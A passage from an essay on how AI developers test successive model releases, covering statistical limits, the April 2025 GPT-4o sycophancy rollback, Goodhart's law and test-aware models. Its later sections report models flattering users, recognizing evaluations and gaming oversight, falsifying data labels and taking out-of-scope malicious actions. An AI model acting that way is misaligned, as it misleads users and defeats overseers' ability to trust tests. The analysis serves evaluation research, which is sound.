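Asking more questions reduces only random error, however. Kaplan also trained a model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a copy trained on good advice. When the models reasoned before answering, their self-interest scores differed by about 1 point, within the noise. With reasoning off, the model trained on harmful advice scored 30 points lower. A developer that tested only with reasoning on would have missed this regression no matter how many questions it asked.

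### Rare failures

A perfect result can also be uninformative if the failure is rare. If a model fails with probability *p* on each of 1,000 independent trials, the chance that it never fails is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5 percent when *p* is about 0.003. Zero failures in 1,000 trials is therefore consistent with a failure rate of about 300 per 100,000. In general, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*, so a developer would need about 30,000 clean trials to rule out a rate above 10 per 100,000.

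OpenAI forecast that forbidden sexual content would rise from 50 to 70 responses per 100,000 in GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests of 1,000 responses, the older model would produce no violations about 61 percent of the time and the newer one about 50 percent of the time, so the two would often look identical. A developer would need about 235,000 responses from each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Yet over a billion responses, the rise would add 200,000 violations.

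Developers can get larger samples by replaying old conversations, as OpenAI does for its forecasts. They can also choose prompts that make failure more common. If the predecessor failed on 20 percent of a difficult set and the candidate on 28 percent, the same 40 percent relative increase, about 440 prompts would be enough to detect it. But the increase on difficult prompts may not match the increase in ordinary use, as OpenAI's results for GPT-5.5 suggest.

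Kübler and colleagues suggest a similar way to shorten tests of ability. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer 12,032 questions ten times with some randomness, then dropped the questions whose result never changed. This nearly halved the test but kept 86 to 89 percent of the changes that appeared when they compared the model with two compressed versions. The method suits compressed copies of one model better than new releases, because it drops questions that the predecessor always gets right, and those are the most likely to reveal that a successor has lost an ability altogether.

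### Choosing the best of several candidates

Noise also inflates the winning score when a developer tests several candidates and picks the best. Suppose ten candidates are equally good and each score has an independent random error of 1 point. The highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average, because the developer has picked the luckiest candidate. The advantage will disappear if the developer tests the winner on new prompts.

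If the candidates really differ, some of the winner's advantage is real. When true quality and the error each have a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner will appear to be about 2.2 points better than the average candidate but will really be about 1.1 points better.

A developer that records the lucky score as its reference value also sets the standard for the next release 1.5 points too high. An equally good candidate will then appear to have regressed, and about a third of the time the apparent drop will exceed a tolerance of 2 points. The developer can avoid this by retesting the released model alongside the new candidate on fresh prompts.

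Testing many candidates until one passes can also let a regression through. A candidate that is 3 points worse than its predecessor has a 16 percent chance of passing under the first rule in the table above. If the developer makes ten such candidates and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 82 percent. The earlier example, in which a developer kept making candidates until one passed, worked only because its tests were perfect. With noisy tests, the developer needs to confirm a pass on questions not used in the selection. Repeatedly tuning a model against one test can also improve its results on that test without improving the model in general.

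Developers also tend to overestimate regressions that they pick out for their size. In a preliminary run across seven traits, Kaplan found the clearest changes in self-interest and acceptance of human oversight, and wrote new questions for those two. The self-interest score fell about 18 points in the first run and 12 points on the new questions. The first estimate was so imprecise that the two results are compatible, but selection would lead us to expect some shrinkage.

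A gate with many tests faces the same difficulty. If a developer runs 40 independent tests on an unchanged model and uses the 5 percent standard for each, it should expect two false alarms on average. One method that Kübler and colleagues propose compares the largest fall on any test with simulations of how large that fall would be if nothing had changed. This method works best when a change has damaged only one ability, while pooling all the answers is better at detecting a small decline across all the tests.

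### Negative flips

Many individual answers can change while the average score stays almost the same. When Kübler and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that used less precise numbers throughout, about 2,200 answers, or 8.7 percent, changed. Roughly equal numbers of answers went from wrong to right and from right to wrong, so the average moved by only 0.04 points.

A *negative flip* is an answer that was right in the old version and is wrong in the new one. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), a study done at Apple, measured negative flips in small open models that are now several generations old. It compared the answers of successive versions that had been trained in the same way for particular tasks. When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1 on a multiple-choice test of language understanding, accuracy rose only from 72.7 to 72.9 percent, but 10.3 percent of all answers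 changed from right to wrong and slightly more changed from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be due to chance in the training rather than to the new base model.

The loss was about 14 percent of the answers that used to be right. This second figure is more useful to someone who relies on the old answers. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate this way, and finds no single signal that predicts in every setting which answers will regress, so developers have no general shortcut for finding them.

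Echterhoff and colleagues also tried to prevent negative flips by training the new version further. They used the old version's predictions as a guide wherever the new version was wrong, and the new version's own predictions elsewhere. This cut negative flips by about 40 percent in the Llama update and raised accuracy to 79.5 percent. It helped much less when the new version was far better than the old one. This training is closer to correction than a veto is, because the difference between the two versions directly shapes the new one.

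Negative flips still occur in recent models. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models on judging whether a document is relevant to a search. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate overall than version 3.1, but with one standard prompt it got wrong 5.7 percent of the judgments that the older model had got right.

A single flip is weak evidence that performance on a question has changed. If both models answer a question correctly half the time, asking each model once will produce a negative flip in a quarter of cases, even though nothing has changed. If the success rate falls from 90 to 60 percent, the same test will produce a negative flip only 36 percent of the time. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) cites measurements on open models in which testing each question once missed 42 percent of the questions whose results had reliably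 changed. Its own comparison of OpenAI models from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol therefore used 50 answers per question from each model, or 45,000 answers per model for 900 questions.

Changes can also be confined to one part of a trait. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tracked a Claude model that its developer, Anthropic, described as fixed. One component of the model's bias in yes-or-no moral questions halved over time while a related component stayed exactly the same. A single summary score could have hidden this change, which may have happened without any change to the model's parameters, because a company can alter how it runs a model.

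### Regression tests for code and classifiers

Testing several qualities separately can reveal changes that an average conceals. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) compared the Python programs that two models write. Each model wrote ten programs for each of 164 short puzzles and 1,140 more realistic tasks. The researchers ran the programs to see whether they worked, measured the running time and memory use of the correct ones, and checked the source code of every program for faults such as duplication.

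When GPT-4o replaced GPT-3.5-turbo, the share of correct solutions rose 4 points on the puzzles and fell 12 points on the realistic tasks. A major cause of the drop was that GPT-4o more often left out an import, the line that makes a software library available. On the realistic tasks, missing imports and declarations rose by about 52 per 100 programs. A user can often fix such a program by adding a line, but until then it fails every test.

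These results are for models queried in January 2025. Abbassi and colleagues did not report error estimates for the changes in correctness. Having the model write ten programs per task reduces the effect of its randomness but does not add tasks. If the result changed on a tenth of the 164 puzzles, the standard error would be about 2.5 points, so the 4-point gain could be due to chance. The 12-point fall on 1,140 tasks is far too large to be due to chance.

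The researchers also had GPT-4o mini judge whether programs by two versions of another model, CodeLlama, were correct. The judge agreed with the test results 80 percent of the time but caught only 40 percent of the incorrect programs. It rated the newer version 3 points worse than the older one, although the tests showed it was 2 points better. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel in a comparison if they affect both models equally, but here they evidently affected the two versions differently.

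*Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) describes a tool that tests whether harmless edits to a text change a model's answer. For example, an extra space should not turn a favourable film review into an unfavourable one. The tool compares two versions of a model only on texts that both classify correctly before editing, which separates sensitivity to the edits from ordinary mistakes. It flags a regression if the share of edited texts that the model handles correctly falls by more than a set amount. Some types of regression stop the release automatically, while others only produce a warning.

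In a trial with four versions of a text classifier, the tool made 81 comparisons and flagged 16 regressions, 11 of which would have blocked a release. In one case, retraining raised accuracy from 46 to 73 percent, so a gate based on accuracy alone would have passed the new version. But the share of texts with extra spaces that the model handled properly fell from 69 to 45 percent. This comparison used 7,513 texts, so chance can't explain the fall.

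The trial was small, and its models only sorted texts into categories, so they were far easier to score than a chatbot. The tool also uses a fixed threshold instead of a statistical test, so a comparison on few texts could trigger a false alarm. It always compares a new version with the last accepted one, so small losses can accumulate.

### Tight and loose control

A release gate cannot block a change in a trait that is too small for its tests to detect. The table gives the rough sample sizes needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a change at the usual significance level.

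| Trait | Change to detect | Approximate sample |
|---|---|---|
| Programming skill, with a tenth of the results changing | A fall of 1 point | 7,800 tasks for both models |
| Forbidden responses | A rise from 50 to 70 per 100,000 | 235,000 responses from each model |
| Tone, judged by experts | 55 percent prefer the old version | 780 side-by-side judgments |

The first sample is large but feasible, because a computer can check whether a program works. Developers can therefore keep scores for mathematics, programming and factual knowledge within about a point of a reference value. They should be able to do the same for common habits that a program can measure, such as the length of answers.

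The second sample is the largest and may also need careful scoring to separate real violations from borderline ones. A gate can prevent a rare failure from becoming common but may not detect a doubling of the failure's rate.

Detecting a regression in tone requires the fewest judgments, but human experts have to make them. At five minutes each, 780 judgments would take about 65 hours, and collecting more would not correct for any preference the experts share. If they compared only 50 pairs of answers and preferred the old version in 30, the result would still be consistent with chance. If OpenAI lets expert doubts block a launch, as it promised, it will sometimes have to act on evidence this weak.

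## Traits that no test covers

A larger test measures a trait more precisely but gives no information about traits outside the test. Developers choose which traits to test, and a chatbot has more traits than anyone has listed. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that had scored well on tests, then withdrew it within days because of a trait that none of its release tests measured.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

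OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried to please users even when this was dishonest or bad for them. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, for example for people emotionally dependent on the model.

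The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy together with the others.

The change to user feedback affected *reinforcement learning*, a part of post-training. In this part, the model answers prompts, software rates the answers, and the training algorithm makes highly rated answers more likely. The rating combines several *reward signals*, for qualities such as correctness and safety, and OpenAI decides how to weight them. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

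OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that memory made the model more sycophantic in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

Training changes that are harmless on their own can cause harm when combined. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point lower than a candid one, and two changes to the training each shift the scores by 0.6 points in favor of the flattering answer. With either change alone, the candid answer still leads by 0.4 points, so the model learns to be candid. With both, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, so the model learns to flatter.

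The combined candidate generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of behavior. The small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while.

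The release process also had no test for sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discourages it. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the process. The company had to weigh good scores against a few testers' impressions, and it relied on the scores.

In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) estimates that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release. He argues that having so many measurements makes it easy to assume they cover everything and to give too little weight to what nobody has measured. He thinks OpenAI made its training more complex faster than it expanded its tests. He considers the model's flattery an error in training and evaluation, though some of his colleagues in the field suspected that OpenAI had intended it.

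The A/B test was a particularly weak check on this update. It counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training had just begun to reward the model for good ratings. A model trained this way will probably do well in such a test whether it has become more useful or only more flattering.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions to the model, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then started adding tests for sycophancy to the release process.

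### What had held sycophancy in check

If OpenAI's explanation is right, its training had been stabilizing a trait that its release gate did not measure. Sycophantic answers received lower ratings from the primary reward signal, so training made them rarer. This was negative feedback, but it ended with training, before the candidate reached the gate.

Someone who looked only at the releases before April 2025 could easily have credited the release gate with keeping sycophancy down, when something other than the gate's feedback was doing so. The mistake has no consequences until someone removes that other cause.

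The explanation rests on OpenAI's early assessment, and the company did not publish an experiment in which it retrained the model without the new signal. Still, there are independent reasons to find it plausible. Lambert argues that when training uses several rewards, the model will improve on whichever is easiest. He also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes a prompt and judges the answer, as happens with the thumbs-up button.

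Other traits may depend on some part of the training in the same way. The primary signal could work without OpenAI's staff knowing all its effects, so they could remove a useful one without realizing it existed. Only a test of the affected trait would have warned them before release.

### The law of requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out a general limit on what any regulator can do, which he explains in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) with a two-player game. The first player, D, stands for the disturbances and picks a row of the table below. The second player, R, stands for the regulator and picks a column, knowing which row D has picked. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome, and R wins if it is *a*.

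| Row picked by D | Column α | Column β | Column γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *b* | *a* | *c* |
| 2 | *a* | *c* | *b* |
| 3 | *c* | *b* | *a* |

R can always win by answering row 1 with β, row 2 with α and row 3 with γ. But if R cannot tell row 1 from row 2, R has to choose the same column for both. No column contains *a* twice, so R will lose on at least one of them.

R also needs enough different moves. Ashby proved that if a table has *r* rows and *c* columns, and no outcome appears twice in a column, then R cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below *r*/*c*. With nine possible disturbances and three moves, at least three outcomes remain. If *V* is the logarithm of the number of possibilities, this becomes the *law of requisite variety*:

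*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(moves).

Ashby concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. A regulator cannot counteract a disturbance if it receives no information about it.

A developer that retrains failed candidates needs many different responses, because examples of honest answers will not repair bad code. Blocking a release takes only one response, since users keep the old model no matter what was wrong with the new one. In Ashby's table, blocking would therefore be a column with the same outcome in every row. The simple version of his law excludes such columns, but his more general version allows outcomes to repeat.

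A gate can work with only two actions, release and block, but it still needs information about the fault. Twenty pass-or-fail tests have about a million possible combinations of results. But if two candidates differ only in sycophancy and no test is sensitive to it, they will get the same results, and a rule based only on those results must treat them alike. Adding eighty mathematics tests would not change this. OpenAI's expert testers did get some information about the fault, but it did not affect the release decision.

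Some faults are hard to anticipate. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) mentions that flawed personality training made OpenAI models talk about goblins too much. Probably no one would have written a test for that in advance. The paper's software for measuring model personality can look for such traits without a prepared list, by having an AI model suggest how two sets of answers differ. A developer could use it to compare a candidate with its predecessor, but people would still have to decide which differences matter.

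People often state a stronger version of Ashby's law, that a regulator needs at least as many moves as there are disturbances. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* rejects this version because it ignores *buffering*, a reduction in variety that requires no response from the regulator. A bacterium, for example, can only make its random movements faster or slower, but this is normally enough to find food and avoid poisons in a complicated environment.

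Ashby contrasted a fencer, who has to see each thrust to parry it, with a tortoise, whose shell protects it against many kinds of blow without any information about them. A release gate is like the fencer because it has to detect a fault. Keeping the same base model and much of the same data is more like having a shell, because it can preserve habits that nobody at the company has noticed.

Dewhurst argues in *The Status of Requisite Variety* (1991) that the law of requisite variety is a limited tautology, and that engineers who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook good designs. Ashby also held that the law does not depend on experiment, since it only describes how outcomes can be arranged in a table. The law implies that if untested traits stay the same, something other than direct testing is responsible, but it gives no basis for predicting that they will drift.

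### How selection on one trait moves another

A gate can still change an untested trait if that trait tends to rise or fall with a tested one. Animal breeders have long known about this effect. LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* describes an experiment on flies whose eyes are at the ends of long stalks. For ten generations, the biologist Gerald Wilkinson bred from the males with the longest stalks relative to their bodies in two populations, and from those with the shortest in two others. He chose the females at random.

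By the end, the average ratio of stalk to body was 1.29 for males in the first group and 1.14 for males in the second. The females' ratios had also changed, to 0.90 and 0.82, although nobody had selected females for their stalks. The difference between the female groups was about half that between the male groups. Some of the same genes affect stalk length in both sexes.

The *response equation* of quantitative genetics describes such side effects. For two traits, the changes in the averages from one generation to the next are

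*R*₁ = *V*₁β₁ + *V*₁₂β₂

*R*₂ = *V*₂β₂ + *V*₁₂β₁.

*V*₁ and *V*₂ are the inherited variances of the traits, and *V*₁₂ is their inherited covariance, which is positive if the traits tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Each β measures how strongly selection favors one trait when the other stays constant.

Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) credit the general form of this equation to a 1979 paper by the biologist Russell Lande. In *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, Lande and Arnold (1983) gave field biologists a way to estimate the βs. Svensson (2023) writes in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* that biologists had typically measured selection on one trait at a time before then, so they could not separate selection on a trait from the side effects of selection on others.

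The side effects of selection on some traits can outweigh direct selection on another. In a group of 634 finches, the 15 percent that survived from 1976 to 1977 had longer bills than average. According to LibreTexts, selection seemed to favor slightly shorter bills, but it favored heavy birds and deep bills much more strongly, and birds with these traits tend to have long bills. In the next generation, the average bill was about 3 percent longer.

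The equation becomes simpler if selection acts only on the first trait, so that β₂ is zero. Dividing one line by the other then gives

*R*₂ = (*V*₁₂ / *V*₁) *R*₁.

If the two traits have equal spreads, *V*₁₂/*V*₁ is the correlation between them.

In the earlier example of a one-sided gate, the measured score rose by 0.58 points per release because the gate rejected large falls and accepted large rises. Suppose that score measures persistence, the developer has no test for restraint, and the changes in these two traits from predecessor to candidate have equal spreads and a correlation of −0.5. Restraint then falls by an average of 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.29 points per release, or about 7 points in 25 releases. Each release would pass the gate, and its scores would not show the fall in restraint.

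The 7-point drop is an average. The standard deviation after 25 releases is about 9.5 points, so restraint would end up lower than it began in a little over three quarters of such families and higher in the rest.

A positive correlation with a tested trait can also protect an untested one, but only if the correlation is strong. The table shows how far an untested trait spreads over 25 releases when a correlated trait has a two-sided gate with a tolerance of 2 points. As before, the changes have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the spread would be 10 points without a gate.

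| Correlation with the tested trait | Gate uses the predecessor | Gate uses a fixed standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 1.1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, even the strict gate barely affects the untested trait. The gate controls only the part of that trait that the tested trait predicts, and the rest continues to accumulate. A developer therefore cannot assume that testing for honesty in factual answers also protects against flattery, unless it has found that the two are very closely related.

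Findeis and colleagues studied one source of correlated change, the preferences of people who judge answers. They used an AI model to decide which of two answers had more of a given trait, then checked how often human raters had preferred that answer. Their measure runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means either that raters showed no preference or that the trait rarely distinguished the answers. In data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, longer answers scored 0.16, more confident answers scored 0.10, and answers that admitted more uncertainty or limitations scored −0.05.

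A developer that selects candidates by such ratings should therefore expect answers to become longer and more confident, and to admit uncertainty less often. The ratings are still useful because they also favored factual accuracy, at 0.11. Findeis and colleagues warn that these are only correlations, and that the raters may not have intended to encourage any of these traits.

The choice of raters may also affect how long a model's answers are. In another set of data, the preference for longer answers was 0.37 for both groups of non-experts, but 0.30 and 0.32 for the two groups of experts. If a developer replaced expert raters with ordinary users, its models might become more long-winded even if the release gate stayed the same.

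The response equation is hard to use for forecasting a particular release. As Stinchcombe and colleagues note, it covers only measured traits. A developer that has never measured restraint can't know how it correlates with persistence. The correlation may also change when the developer changes its training, just as a new reward signal can change how much flattery is rewarded.

### A habit that lasted through three releases

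An untested trait does not necessarily drift. Jacopin (2026), in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, asked models to program a priority queue, a structure that keeps track of the most urgent item in a collection. The instructions included tests for the program, and Jacopin checked whether the models kept them in their answers. Programmers may want to keep the tests so that they can check later changes.

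Three successive versions of Anthropic's largest model at the time, Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5, wrote correct Rust programs but dropped all the supplied tests. Jacopin thinks the models treated the tests as a description of what the program should do rather than as text to reproduce. Claude Opus 4.6 kept all 28 tests in each of ten runs, and its programs passed them.

Anthropic's smaller Haiku models showed a different pattern with tests written in Python. Haiku 3 kept all the tests, Haiku 3.5 removed all of them, and Haiku 4.5 kept them again. Comparing only Haiku 3 with Haiku 4.5 would have shown no change.

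These results differ from the gradual drift in the 25-release example. A habit such as dropping tests can be all or nothing, in which case it may persist through several retrainings and then reverse in one. A programmer who had studied Opus 4 would have correctly predicted what Opus 4.1 and 4.5 did with the tests but been wrong about Opus 4.6.

The evidence for the three older Opus models is thin because Jacopin ran each of them only once on this task. Even if each model dropped the tests in only half of all runs, there would be a one in eight chance of all three dropping them. A single run can mislead. Mistral Medium, for example, kept the Rust tests in all 50 runs of one experiment but dropped them in a single run of another. The evidence for Opus 4.6 is stronger because it kept the tests in all ten runs, which would be unlikely if it kept them less than about 74 percent of the time.

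The habit was also narrow, since Opus 4.5 dropped the Rust tests but kept all 26 tests in one of the Python formats that Jacopin tried. If Anthropic had checked only Python, it would have missed the problem in Rust. A test can therefore miss a fault that its name suggests it covers.

We do not know whether Anthropic tested for this habit. It may have noticed the missing tests and corrected the habit in Opus 4.6, or the habit may have disappeared as a side effect of another change. If Anthropic had no such test, shared data and training methods are the most likely reason the habit lasted so long.

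### Tone, style and personality across versions

Studies report different patterns for different conversational traits. Sycophancy has recently been fairly stable across many developers taken together. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models by release date and found that all of them gave more arguments for a user's view than against it. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but the upward trend since 2024 is small and could easily be due to chance.

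A flat trend across developers can hide changes within a family. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured sycophancy in three generations of Google's Gemini models, with higher scores for more sycophantic answers. The average was 1.43 for Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. The first and last were statistically indistinguishable, but Gemini 2.5 was clearly different from both. The overall effect was small because the increase was concentrated in certain kinds of question and versions of the model.

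The scores don't show whether Google corrected the increase or sycophancy fell as a side effect of other changes. They are also weak evidence about untested traits, because developers had good reason to test for sycophancy after OpenAI's experience in April 2025. The same applies to OpenAI's models. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and disagreed with users more, though it still averaged nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn.

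Broader personality traits are harder to compare across versions. Findeis and colleagues measure how much a model shows a trait by having an AI model compare its answers with other models' answers to the same prompts. A high score for confidence therefore means only that the model sounds more confident than the others in the comparison. If a developer scored two versions against different sets of competitors, the scores could differ even if the versions behaved alike. Comparing the two versions directly would avoid this.

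A better example of an untested trait may be how a model answers when nearly any answer would do, such as when someone asks it to name a color. *The One-Word Census* (2026) put such questions to 105 models and scored each answer higher the fewer models gave it. Within the families of six major developers, newer models tended to give more common answers. The correlation between release order and how unusual the answers were was weak, at −0.27, but probably not due to chance.

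The change was clearest for questions on which at least 80 percent of the models agreed. On these, the newest model in each family averaged 0.48 bits and the oldest averaged 1.04, which correspond roughly to answers that 72 percent and 49 percent of models would give. A developer is unlikely to block a release because the model named the same color as other models, so release gates probably had no direct influence on this trait. Selection on other traits may have changed it indirectly, or developers may have come to use more similar data. Newer models may also be larger, and the study could not separate the effects of size and generation.

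Answers in the DeepSeek family became more varied instead. One of its older models gave the same answer all eight times on 35 of the 96 questions, while a later one did so on only 7. The later model sometimes chose Esperanto as its example of a language. A trend across several families therefore doesn't reliably predict how the next release in any one of them will behave.

Writing style seems to depend little on the model family. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) grouped models by measurable features of their prose and found that models from the same company usually fell into different groups. GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo were grouped together, but the Claude models were mixed with GPT and Gemini models in one large group. A competitor's current model may therefore be almost as useful as the last Claude model for predicting the next Claude model's prose style.

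Most of these comparisons assume that a model stays the same while it keeps its name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested one model twice through OpenAI's API, two months apart, and got completely different results. Kaplan explains that OpenAI can point the same name to an updated version, and that the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. He also points out that none of the earlier studies of behavior change he reviewed, including this one, states how small a change it could detect.

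## When a score stands in for the trait

If OpenAI had tested for sycophancy, it would have had a score to consult before releasing the flattering GPT-4o update. But a release gate responds to the score, which is only a proxy for the trait, so a developer can keep the score steady through many releases while the trait changes.

### Goodhart's law

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less informative once people use it as a target. Its simplest form is a matter of arithmetic. Let a candidate's score be

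*S* = *T* + *E*,

where *T* is the trait and *E* is everything else that affects the score. On an honesty test, *E* might include the length of the answers, if the grader tends to mistake long answers for candid ones. Suppose that *T* and *E* vary independently among candidates, along bell curves with equal variances. A candidate that scores 1 point above the average is then only half a point more honest on average. The other half point comes from *E*.

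This kind of error is harder to remove than chance error. Retesting on new questions will expose a candidate that scored well by luck, but a long-winded candidate will be long-winded on the new questions too. A larger test measures *T* + *E* more precisely without separating them.

In the example of 25 releases, each release changed the score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the trait and the error contribute equally to those changes, the trait's spread after 25 releases is 7.1 points without a gate. A two-sided gate with a fixed standard cuts the score's spread from 10 points to 1.1, but the trait's spread only to about 5. A fall in honesty can pass the gate if longer answers raise the score enough to offset it.

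### Pass marks and retraining

A pass mark selects less strongly for high scores than choosing the top scorer does. Suppose candidates score 80 on average with a standard deviation of 2, and the developer accepts anything above 78. The accepted candidates average 80.6, and *E* accounts for 0.3 points of that 0.6-point rise. If the developer instead made 100 candidates and chose the highest scorer, its score would be about 85, and *E* would account for 2.5 points of the 5-point rise.

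But a pass mark selects weakly only if most candidates would pass anyway. In an earlier example, candidates averaged 72 with a standard deviation of 4 and had to reach 80, which took 44 attempts on average. Those that pass score 81.5 on average, but if half of the variance is error, their true honesty averages only about 76.7. A developer whose old model had a true honesty of 80 would then release a less honest model with a higher score.

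Retraining a failed candidate can be worse, because most of the gain in score may come from something other than the trait. In the simplest training algorithms, each parameter moves in proportion to its effect on the score. Suppose that one parameter makes the model more honest, which raises the score by 1 point per unit moved, and another makes its answers longer, which raises the score by 2 points per unit. The second parameter moves twice as far and adds twice as much per unit, so length adds four times as many points as honesty. If the candidate needs 8 more points to pass, 1.6 come from honesty and 6.4 from length.

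That calculation assumes that the developer trains directly on the test's grader, or on one with the same weakness. If staff instead work out why the candidate was dishonest and write new examples to address the cause, training will do less to reward answers that exploit the grader's quirks. Still, the retraining that can turn a release gate into negative feedback is also the step most likely to make the score a worse measure of the trait.

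### Reusing one test

Developers can overfit to a test without training on it. If they keep each change that raises the score and drop each one that lowers it, they gradually fit the training recipe to those particular questions. This is called *adaptive overfitting* because each choice depends on earlier results.

No skill can help on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose correct answers were decided by coin tosses. If someone submits 101 random answer sheets and learns each score, the best sheet will score about 54 percent. They can do better by reversing every answer on the sheets that scored below half, then taking a majority vote across all the sheets on each question. The combined sheet will score about 60 percent on this test and about 50 percent on any other test of this kind.

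In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an attack of this kind on machine-learning competitions. They propose announcing a new score only if it beats the best previous score by a set margin, and otherwise repeating the previous best. Most of the random sheets would then reveal nothing about the answers.

Dwork, Feldman, Hardt and colleagues (2015) propose a different remedy in *The Reusable Holdout*. The developer has a practice set that staff can see and a hidden set that they can't. When staff ask for a score, a program compares the results on the two sets. If they roughly agree, it returns the practice score, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden questions. If they disagree, staff have probably overfitted to the practice set, so the program returns the hidden score with some random noise added. It can give only a limited number of these noisy answers.

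A developer can also keep one source of test questions out of training. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks written by other models, half of them by a model that had produced none of Astra's training data. Astra's success against that half is better evidence that it resists jailbreaks in general.

These methods protect against overfitting to particular questions, but a test that gives higher scores to long answers will do so even if its questions are completely hidden.

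### Tests that models recognize

A test of conduct can also fail when the model recognizes it as a test (*evaluation awareness*) and behaves differently. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the study behind OpenAI's simulation method, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work as ordinary use or evaluation. It classified 5.4 percent of about 300,000 real conversations as evaluations, compared with between 98.9 and 100 percent of the transcripts in each of the six traditional groups of tests.

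The model seemed to rely mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of its mistakes on real conversations involved users who were informally testing the model or wanted help with schoolwork. When OpenAI replayed old conversations with new answers, the model labeled 5.1 percent of them as evaluations, close to the rate for real use.

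A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so Williams and colleagues also searched GPT-5.2's *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a task before answering. On tests designed to reveal scheming, the model reasoned explicitly that someone was evaluating its alignment in 26.8 percent of transcripts, compared with 0.018 percent in real use. *Metagaming*, which is any reasoning about how a model will be graded, rewarded or monitored, appeared in 62 percent of the scheming tests, 76 percent of the tests for cheating and 0.12 percent of real conversations.

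Recognizing a mathematics test may not matter much, since the model still has to solve the problems. It matters more in tests of traits such as honesty and restraint. Suppose two successive models each deceive users in 1 percent of the situations they recognize as tests, but the rate in ordinary use rises from 1 percent in the first model to 5 percent in the second. A release gate based on recognizable tests will show no change.

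The evidence that models recognize tests is stronger than the evidence that this recognition changes their behavior. Williams and colleagues found that awareness and metagaming seemed to affect the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations. OpenAI looks for a similar pattern that it calls *oversight gaming*, in which a model acts on its reasoning about oversight in a way that makes the result less meaningful. But another model judges whether this happened by reading the chain of thought, and OpenAI cautions that this judgment does not establish cause and effect.

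Outside testers of GPT-6 Astra reached different conclusions about what its awareness of being evaluated implied. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41 percent of samples at one setting and 51 percent at the highest setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

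The UK's AI Security Institute had the opposite problem, because Astra misbehaved in the institute's simulations while often considering that they might not be real. If Astra attacks forbidden targets only when it correctly judges them to be simulated, the test exaggerates the danger. But models from other developers had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before they overstepped. Recognizing a simulation can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, so a developer can't correct every score in the same direction.

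The institute's results also depended heavily on the wording of the task. When the institute did not specify whether internet access was allowed, Astra took malicious actions outside its scope in 60 of 499 runs. When the institute ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. A developer that used only the second wording might conclude that the fault had almost disappeared, although users often leave such limits unstated.

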